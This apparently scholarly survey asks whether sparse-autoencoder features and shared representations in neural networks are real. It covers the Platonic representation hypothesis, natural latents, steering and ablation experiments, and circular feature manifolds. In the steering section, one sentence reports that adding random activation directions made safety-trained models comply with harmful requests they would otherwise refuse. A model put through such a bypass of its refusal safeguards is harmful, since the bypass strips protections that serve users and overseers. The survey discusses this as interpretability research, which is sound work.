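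An image classifier and a language model have different layers and take different inputs, so they are hard to compare directly. Huh and colleagues compare their kernels. A network's kernel lists how similar it makes each pair of inputs, as measured by the dot product of their activations:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ).

The image model gets pictures from Wikipedia and the language model gets their captions. For each picture, the researchers find its nearest neighbours among the other pictures and its caption's nearest neighbours among the other captions. If each list has ten entries and the two lists share three of them, that pair scores 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score across all pairs.

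Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text were also better aligned with the image models. But the highest alignment between a language model and an image model was 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a strong alignment obscured by noise or a poor one. The score is the average fraction of an item's nearest neighbours that two models share. For unrelated models, its expected value is the number of neighbours divided by one less than the number of items, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items. So 0.16 is well above chance, but it means that the two models share fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average.

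They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised learner that distinguishes things that occur together from things that don't. In its ideal representation, the dot product of two items equals, up to a constant,

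log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If forks and plates each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If each scene had one picture and one sentence, and neither lost any information, the words would occur together exactly as often as the objects. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on sentences would then learn the same kernel.

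Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that models will align only to the extent that their data contain the same information. They found that longer, more detailed captions improved alignment. Image models trained on captions aligned best with language models, as one would expect, but this is weaker evidence of convergence because training on captions makes them less independent of language models.

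The main limitation for realism about *features* is that a kernel contains no information about individual units. Rotations preserve dot products, so rotating all of a network's activations leaves its kernel unchanged. Two networks could therefore have identical kernels without sharing a single neuron, and two incompatible dictionaries could describe the same kernel. Even complete convergence would support independence without showing that any particular set of directions is the network's own. Huh and colleagues mention one finding that is more directly about units, the "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of image models.

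Some models of atoms show similar convergence, and chemical elements are a standard example of natural kinds. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven models that predict how atoms interact organised atoms in similar ways, despite their different designs and data. A combined map preserved trends from the periodic table. This is one of the better cases for premise 4, since chemists established those trends without neural networks. But models of this kind usually receive each atom's element as input, so they learn how the kinds are related without discovering the kinds themselves.

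### Replies to the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was an artifact of how similarity was measured. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, gives even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Bigger models therefore look more similar even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, which raises the scores of deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

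To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and repeated the analysis many times. They set the new zero at the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

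The "Aristotelian" hypothesis is that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry. Its proponents consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation, since networks that matched in their whole geometry would also match in their neighbourhoods.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways. CKA covers all the data and depends on numerical similarities, while the nearest-neighbour measure covers small regions and ignores exact distances. They therefore built a measure that covers all the data but ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item. After the same correction, this overlap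 also generally rose with the models' ability, so their agreement about which items are related isn't only local.

They then gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling and a smaller τ requires closer agreement. As τ fell, the trend with ability flattened. At their middle setting, τ = 0.01, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37. Exact distances unsurprisingly converge less under such a strict standard, but the gradual weakening of the trend is still informative.

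Physicists use "universality" for something similar. Near certain critical points, magnets and fluids obey the same laws although they are made of different things. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin, et al., 2026) compares the representations shared by different models to these critical phenomena. In physics, the shared laws hold because most details of the parts don't matter, so a realist about units should be wary of the comparison.

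Other critics accept the convergence but dispute what it means. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem Fodor raised about the mind. If a state is active for dogs and also for horses in bad light, why does it represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, instead of correctly representing "dog or badly lit horse"? Two networks could share this state and make the same mistakes, and that wouldn't settle what it represents. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for. This seems right, and it means that comparing activations isn't enough to establish what the networks represent.

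*Reality and Practice*, a relational reading of the hypothesis, accepts its mathematics but not its Platonism. A kernel contains only relations between data points, and the ideal kernel is a statistic about what occurs together in the data. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that games have no single property in common, only overlapping resemblances. It treats categories as useful compressions of such resemblances, and the models' shared geometry as a snapshot of human practice, which changes over time. On this reading, pictures and captions are not independent in the way Perrin's methods were, because people produced both. But the paper also holds that physical constraints shape human practice, so at least some of the shared structure presumably comes from the world.

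Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain alignment between the representations of different systems by overlapping constraints. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as the animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet markings on flowers that humans can't see, but they don't see red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to networks, whose architecture, data and objectives determine what they represent. They expect some systems to share some representations, and the differences to be systematic. If all systems were approaching a single best representation, they argue, the differences should be noise. Instead, many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, and networks trained to tell dog breeds apart detect different things from networks trained to find tumours.

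This is a good case for weak universality over strong, but it is less decisive against Huh and colleagues, who explicitly exempt special-purpose systems, because bees are highly specialized. The disagreement is about what happens as models take on more tasks. Bosch and colleagues suspect that even a very general model would need some way to select the information relevant to each task.

### Natural latents

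John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried with David Lorell to work out in advance which abstractions different learners must share. Their central concept is the natural latent, where "latent" means a hidden variable, as in statistics, not a unit of an SAE.

Suppose someone flips a bent coin many times and divides the flips into two halves. Once you know the coin's bias, the first half gives you no more information about the second, a property Wentworth calls mediation. You can also estimate the bias accurately from either half alone, which he calls redundancy. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent too, since you can estimate it from either of two distant regions of the gas, and those regions are nearly unrelated once you know it.

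Now suppose that Alice explains the flips with a natural latent A, while Bob makes the same predictions with a different variable B that satisfies mediation. Given B, the two halves are independent. But A can be read from either half. If A could still vary once B was fixed, the two halves would vary together, which contradicts their independence. So B must determine A. If B is also a natural latent, the same argument shows that A determines B, and Alice and Bob can translate between their variables. (With a finite number of flips this is only approximately true, and Wentworth and Lorell prove versions with error bounds.)

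The theorem improves on vague talk of nature's joints, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the data into parts. Many things may also have no natural latent. Wentworth's broader hypothesis is that important everyday concepts do have natural latents, but the theorem doesn't establish this empirical claim.

The theorem also establishes, at best, what information two learners share. It does not identify the units or directions they use to store it, because any relabelling that loses no information is equally natural. The coin's bias and its logarithm, for example, both qualify as natural latents. If a natural latent contained facts about heat, rain and wind, it could be recorded equally well with "rainy" and "windy" or with Miller's "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan".

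### Patterns that only networks see

The argument from shared features to natural kinds is hardest to assess for patterns that many networks use but people can't see. Engineers can make an image classifier confidently label a photograph of a dog as a cat by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Such photographs are called adversarial examples, and those made to fool one network often fool others with different architectures.

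In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each image slightly so that a classifier would assign it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, most of the new pictures look mislabelled, such as dogs labelled "cat". But a new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing.

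So the tiny changes must contain patterns that help predict the class of ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the image can reverse them. Here "feature" means a property of the image, not a unit of the network. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, which would explain why the same altered photographs fool several of them.

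These patterns are shared and predictive, so by the realist's argument they should track natural kinds. One can accept this conclusion, since neither Mill nor Boyd requires a kind to be visible to people. The ultraviolet markings on flowers existed before anyone had an instrument to see them. On this view, networks have learned something true about dogs that people don't see.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner cautioned in 2020 that some of the patterns may be artefacts of the way a network processes images, roughly as lens flare is an artefact of the way a camera handles light. Lens flare is systematic, occurs in other cameras too, and carries information about where the sun is, but it isn't an object in the scene. A shared artefact can therefore be predictive without corresponding to any kind of thing in the scene. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some adversarial examples are simply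 errors. He made altered images that fool one network, don't transfer to others, and teach a new network nothing useful.

Later evidence suggests that the patterns depend substantially on the training task. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that patterns useful to networks trained on labels are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. This fits Bosch and colleagues' account better than the Platonic one, because the patterns are shared mostly among networks trained on the same task.

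A researcher could investigate where a particular pattern comes from by checking whether it still predicts "dog" in photographs from another source. If it comes from how one data set's images were shrunk and compressed, it should stop working. If it comes from the fine texture of fur, it should keep working with any camera sharp enough to record fur. In that case, people's inability to see the pattern would not be a good reason to deny that it tracks dogs.

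## Intervening on features as evidence that they are real

Most of the evidence so far comes from recording and analysing activations. Researchers can also change an activation partway through a computation and see what the network does next. Many regard this as the best evidence that a feature is real, and a well-known philosopher of science has defended the idea.

### Electrons, holes and giraffes

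In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking described physicists who were looking for free quarks by measuring the charge on a tiny ball of niobium. To adjust the charge, they sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". His view, entity realism, is that we should believe in an entity once we can use it to affect something else, even if we doubt our theories about it. Experimenting *on* the entity isn't enough. The physicists were using electrons to look for quarks, not testing whether electrons exist. By this standard, steering with a French latent to check that it stands for French is weak evidence that the latent is real. Using the latent to learn something else, such as whether a model's refusals depend on the language of the request, would be stronger evidence.

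James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines an intervention on X for testing whether X causes Y. The intervention must override whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. In a neural network, the first and third conditions are easy to meet, because a researcher can overwrite a number and rerun the same input. The second is much harder. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), adding 1 along "cat" also adds 0.6 along "happy". A later layer that reads along the "happy" direction will respond too, and the researcher may credit the whole effect to "cat".

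The main objection to Hacking comes from solid-state physics. In a semiconductor, an electron can leave a gap in an otherwise full band of energy levels. When a neighbouring electron fills the gap, the gap moves the other way, as an empty seat moves along a row when people shift up one at a time. Physicists call the gap a hole and treat it as a particle with a positive charge and its own mass. Engineers inject holes into transistors and move them with electric fields, so holes pass Hacking's test. Yet the crystal consists only of nuclei and electrons. Axel Gelfert argued in 2003 that manipulation therefore can't distinguish basic constituents from quasi-particles such as holes, which are the collective behaviour of many other particles.

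A defender of Hacking can answer that holes are real but not basic, like Dennett's gliders. This is probably the best reply, but it gives up a claim that matters to a realist about features. The giraffe latent in the imagined drawing network is much like a hole, because adding its direction affects the drawing only by shifting the fifty numbers that the later layers read. Successful manipulation shows that there is a dependable pattern, but not that the pattern is one of the units with which the network computes.

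### How steering and ablation work

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet as follows.

1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE was trained on, and let the encoder compute the amount of each latent.
2. Split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, which is whatever the reconstruction misses.
3. Replace the chosen latent's amount zᵢ with a fixed value c, and leave all the other latents alone.
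4. Decode, add the error back, and let the later layers continue from the result. Do this at every token.

Nearly everything in this procedure cancels out. If the original activation is x, the new one is

x + (c − zᵢ)aᵢ,

so steering adds a multiple of one direction, and the rest of the dictionary makes no difference. A researcher could do the same with a direction from a probe or a random number generator.

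Ablation is the special case c = 0. In the toy dictionary, latent 4 ("French") has an amount of 5 on the token "pont". Removing it subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from (3.1, 3.9, 2.0) and leaves (0.1, −0.1, 2.0), which has almost nothing in the French direction. The researcher then measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes.

The best-known early demonstrations date from May 2024. One latent in the smallest of the three dictionaries responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and was labelled "transit infrastructure". When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk". With this latent fixed at five times its highest value in the SAE's training data, the model answered "Walk across the bridge". The label was based only on texts that activated the latent, and the question did not activate it, so the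 experiment fairly tested a prediction made from the label.

The ablation experiments were less famous but arguably more informative. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento). Removing the latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers had the largest effects, although the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active. Removing the California latent had little effect when the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, as one would hope. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. Across two prompts that they examined in full, the correlation between a latent's activity and the effect of removing it was only 0.12, so activity is a poor guide to whether later layers use a latent.

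### Three ways for steering to mislead

When steering, Templeton and colleagues typically had to set latents outside their observed range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. They suspected that large values were necessary because they were changing only one latent, which would normally be active together with related ones.

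If latent 4 never exceeds 6 on ordinary text, fixing it at five times that maximum for "pont" gives (18.1, 23.9, 2.0). The activation's length rises from about 5.4 to 30. Because later layers normalise their inputs, the third entry shrinks from 37% of the total length to 7%. The intervention has added French, but it has also made most of whatever else the activation contained much smaller relative to the whole. Any direction will change the output if a researcher adds enough of it. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding random directions could make safety-trained models comply with some harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and nobody would conclude that each random direction was a feature for compliance.

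A change can also act through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. It can occur in a network with just three neurons, which take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also equals x but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero.

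Suppose a researcher gives the network the input 1 and tries to make it behave as if the input were 5. She changes only the activation's component along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the first two neurons, replacing it with its value from a run with the input 5. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as intended. But the third neuron, which normally determines the output, still has the value 1. The intervention instead copied information from the first neuron, which does not affect the output, into the second, which does but is normally 0. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported that searches for directions in GPT-2 can find solutions of this kind.

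Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. A good direction may have a harmless part that no later layer reads. They also attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point seems right, so an unread part shouldn't by itself disqualify a direction. But the toy case still shows that a successful change in the output isn't sufficient evidence. A useful check is to remove the unread part and repeat the intervention. In the toy network this leaves the direction (0, 1, 0), along which both inputs have the value zero, so copying that value from one input to the other changes nothing. The third neuron's direction would pass this check.

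Finally, many different directions can have the same effect. If a later layer reads only the weighted sum with weights (1, 0.5, 0), adding (1, 0, 0) and adding (0, 2, 0) both raise it by 1, although the two directions are perpendicular. Real layers read many sums, which should reduce the number of directions with the same effect, but perhaps not by much. In 2024 Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Turner found more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions in a small chat model that each made it respond with code, and at most one of these can be *the* feature for writing code.

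### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 public SAEs, one per layer, each with 32,768 latents that another language model had labeled.

The basic results held up. One latent in layer 18, labelled as detecting coffee, was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but steering with this latent at a strength of 2 changed the answer to coffee. Steering at −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a part of the Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. Latents for sadness, list-making and hypothetical phrases such as "would have" also behaved as labelled. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in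 late layers it had little effect.

Other latents gave worse results. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". At a strength of −20, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Ronge and colleagues count this against the claim that SAEs find human concepts. The example does refute the label, but it is also some evidence that the network uses the latent, because the latent's activity and its effect both concern the letters "coff".

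When Ronge and colleagues steered a model with a tennis latent, the favourite sport it named changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" produced the American robin at every strength they tried. One for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar had begun to break down. Layer 18 had five latents with coffee in their labels. For each label, they chose ten phrases that fitted it especially well, but the matching latent was the most active in only two of the five sets, after adjusting for differences in scale.

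These examples are hand-picked, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't show what share of latents fail in this way. They argue that a tool for safety-critical work shouldn't fail this easily. Some of the failures are hard to interpret because the model picks its words partly at random, so any small disturbance might be enough to change the output from baseball to soccer. Repeating the experiment many times, with random directions as well as the tennis latent, would help settle this. Ronge and colleagues' recommendation is close to instrumentalism. They want researchers to ask first what changing a latent does, and how reliably, and only then what it represents.

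### Steering scores

Larger comparisons of steering need a way to grade the results. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark led by Zhengxuan Wu, has a language model give each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the intended concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. A zero on any of them gives 0, even if the answer includes the intended concept.

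AxBench used two sizes of Gemma 2, with layers from each, and 500 concepts taken from the labels of public SAE latents. This choice of concepts ought to have favoured SAEs, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average. The difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, scored about 0.24, and SAE latents scored about 0.17. AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept. The difference in means ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for SAEs.

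It isn't surprising that the difference in means did better than the SAE, since it learns from labelled examples and an SAE doesn't. But prompting changed behaviour best, and it doesn't identify any internal unit. This is a problem for a realist who relies on steering, because it shows that a method can control behaviour well without giving a correct account of the network's units.

Another explanation of the low scores is that AxBench chose latents by their labels rather than their effects. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether SAEs whose labels are more predictive are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well the labels predicted which texts activate its latents. They then steered with 100 labelled latents and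 scored the results with AxBench's method. For each latent, they tried six steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

The rank correlation between the two measures, Kendall's tau, was 0.298, so if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with better labels is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the SAEs with the fewest active latents, and it disappeared for those with the most.

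Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that, when amplified, had an unusually large effect on the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores improved considerably.

| Latents used | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 3B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by an earlier output-based method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

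(They report a 52.52% improvement over the earlier method. That number is the average difference between two percentage gains, both measured from the unselected latents. Compared with the earlier method's own scores, the improvement in the table averages about 30%.)

After this selection, the correlation with label quality fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some fall is expected when researchers keep only the latents with the largest effects. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it can't show that well-labelled latents steer no better than badly labelled ones within the same dictionary. But it does show that a realist can't simply treat good labels and good steering as two signs of the same thing.

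### Latents that never activate

Researchers can test interventions more strictly in a toy network whose features they know. Bal (2026) did this in a small study, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The network compressed 32 artificial features into eight numbers and kept 22 of the features. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar direction. He then presented each feature alone, 500 times, and checked whether its latent ever became active. A latent that never did is causally inert for that feature, because removing it has no effect when the feature is presented.

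Bal's headline result is that up to 77% of the latents that passed the usual standard for recovering a feature, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, were inert, but the details don't support this. The figure comes from a deliberately poor SAE in which 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the standard. SAEs with those settings recovered only about 11% of the features on average, or two or three of the 22. So 77% is the share of *best available* matches that were inert, and most of those matches fell below the standard. When Bal retrained everything under stricter controls, 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed, and three of these (17%) were inert. In a good SAE, two of 22 were inert both before and after the retraining.

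The inert latents in the good SAE had directions that matched almost perfectly, with cosine similarities above 0.999. The toy network stored pairs of features at opposite ends of the same line. A latent along this line activates for the feature at one end and stays at zero for the feature at the other, since latents can't be negative. But when Bal forced such a latent to a negative value, the second feature's output rose 200 to 300 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. A direction can therefore be excellent for steering even when its latent doesn't indicate whether the feature is present.

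Even this may overstate the SAE's failure. The matching ignored signs, so it could have missed a second latent pointing the other way. Each feature was present 5% of the time, with an average squared size of a third. If their directions have a length of about 1, failing to represent both features would add about 0.03 to the SAE's average error. The total reported error for SAEs of this kind was about 0.01, so other latents were probably representing the two features.

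Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2, using a looser matching standard of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched latents was inert. Removing a matched latent typically changed the model's predictions for words related to its concept only 1.6 times as much as for words related to the other concepts. Seven latents are far too few to estimate a rate.

### A stricter criterion

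These problems suggest that an intervention is good evidence for a feature only if it meets four conditions.

1. It changes the behaviour in question much more than it changes anything else.
2. It works at strengths that occur on ordinary text, and so doesn't depend on pushing the activation somewhere it never goes.
3. It works clearly better than random directions of the same size, which serve as the null model.
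4. The researcher predicted the effect in advance, preferably for a kind of text that played no part in choosing the label.

Removing a latent and adding it are separate tests, as the opposite-ends case shows, so a latent should pass both before anyone claims that the network uses it and that it can steer the network. The mapping from activations to the supposed feature must also be simple. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily flexible, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be made to pass the causal test for implementing any algorithm. A single direction is about as inflexible as a mapping can be, so this result is a much bigger problem for more elaborate methods than for ordinary steering.

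The transit latent meets the fourth condition but not the second, since its effect required five times its normal maximum. Templeton and colleagues compared seven latents with directions built from one or two pairs of example texts. These directions worked as well as the latents in two cases and failed in five. That is encouraging, but the directions were not random, and more examples might have improved them. The Kobe Bryant latents do well on the second condition, because zero is a normal value for a latent. They partly meet the first, because the California latent mattered for the question about the state but not for the one about the rival. But the researchers picked this example because it was clear. Ronge and colleagues' coffee latent had the effects its label predicted in both directions, but they tested it on a handful of prompts and without a random comparison.

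The best candidates are vectors built by hand, not latents. Makelov, Lange and Nanda made them for names in GPT-2's sentence-completion task, and interventions with them used ordinary values and usually had the predicted effects. None of the latents from large language models discussed here has met all four conditions.

A feature that fails one of these conditions may still be real. In the same GPT-2 task, researchers found backup attention heads that take over when the usual ones are removed, so an ablation can have little effect even if the network normally relies on what was removed. Requiring specificity can also be too strict. In Bushnaq's imagined model, adding the elephant direction would also change the size and greyness that other circuits read, so the elephant feature would look unspecific even though the network uses it.

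## Structure that single directions do not capture

Most of the tests so far assume that a feature is a single direction, present to varying degrees. Some properties don't fit this assumption easily. The days of the week form a cycle, so a network that placed them along a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. A realist who holds that every feature is a direction has to explain such cases or change her account of what a feature is.

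### The days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped latents whose directions had high cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In both models, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the seven days of the week in order, and those from another formed a circle of months.

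A pair of coordinates, such as a place's latitude and longitude, might be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible. A point at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second has to be 0.8 or −0.8. When they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by irreducibility, the group for days of the week ranked 9th.

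To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, although it also has the circle. The intervention had four steps.

1. Give each day a point on a circle, 360/7 or about 51 degrees from the next.
2. Train a linear probe that predicts this point from the five main components of the activation at the day's token.
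3. Replace the point with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from the old answer to the answer for the new day.

After step 3, the activation contains no other information about which day the prompt mentioned. In early layers, the intervention still worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. When Engels and colleagues moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle. The swap between days is better evidence than most steering experiments provide, because it moves the point only to places on the circle where other days normally lie. The points inside and outside the circle are more artificial, since ordinary prompts don't produce them. Engels and colleagues did not compare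 the circle with random planes, and averaging away the rest of the activation is itself a large change. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The circle may therefore encode the day without being where the addition happens.

### Seven points or a ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that interpretation on Llama 3.1 8B. It found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

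They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards that of an adjacent day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle, which they derived from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

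When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at an early layer, the model's later activations hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between days either. They were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once that shift was subtracted, the activations formed seven clusters. On this evidence, the network has seven states in a meaningful order, and the curve between them is the researchers' interpolation. Gupta and colleagues note that days are discrete, so the result may not apply to something continuous like colour.

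The seven spokes may give some support to one-dimensional features, because they look like seven directions and activations moved inwards along a spoke when the text was less clear about the day. But the seven directions share a plane, so they can't vary independently. If Monday is at 0 degrees and Wednesday at 103, half of one plus half of the other points at 51 degrees, which is Tuesday, with 62% of the usual length. From the activation alone, nobody could tell an even mixture of Monday and Wednesday from a weak Tuesday. The network seems to avoid this problem by not mixing days. When a text left two days possible, the activation stayed near the spoke of one of them.

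### Counting characters

A 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic offers a better candidate for a continuous curve. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line and judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers found that the activations for different character counts lie along a curve that winds through about six dimensions.

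The curve may wind because winding keeps neighbouring counts similar and still separates counts that are further apart. If the counts from 1 to 150 were spaced along a straight line of limited length, neighbours would be so close that a little interference could confuse them. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Some attention heads in effect rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. The heads therefore operate on the whole curve, which the weekday experiments didn't show for the circle.

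Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition, which requires smoothness.

### What an SAE does to a circle

Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE has n latents with unit-length directions at equal angles around it. If only one latent may be active at a time, the best choice is the nearest, and the average squared error is

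½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)).

If two may be active at once, the neighbours on either side of a point can reconstruct it exactly. The sparsity penalty then depends on the sum of their activations, which averages tan(π/n) / (π/n).

| Latents on the circle | Squared error with one active | Total amount with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Both columns keep falling as n grows, so adding a latent always lowers the loss, though by less each time. The circle and its plane stay the same, but a larger dictionary covers the circle with more, narrower latents. A researcher who reads the labels one by one would see a list of detectors and might not notice that they form a circle.

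In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and saw this tiling with 4, 8 and 24 latents. They worried that SAEs would miss rare features because latents used on common manifolds are unavailable for them. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to dictionary size. If β is smaller, it grows only as the dictionary size to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation with a single slow-to-saturate manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

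They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. They also found that the tiling stopped early when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in angle. The weekday activations vary in both ways. Engels and colleagues thought the whole shape was closer to a cone than a circle, since the days could be present more or less strongly. So the problem may be smaller in practice than in the simulation.

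Real SAEs do not tile manifolds neatly. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and is active at every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own piece. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the manifold. They trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied, which is dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the SAEs had latents for the final digit, active every ten years, alongside others that carried information about the decade.

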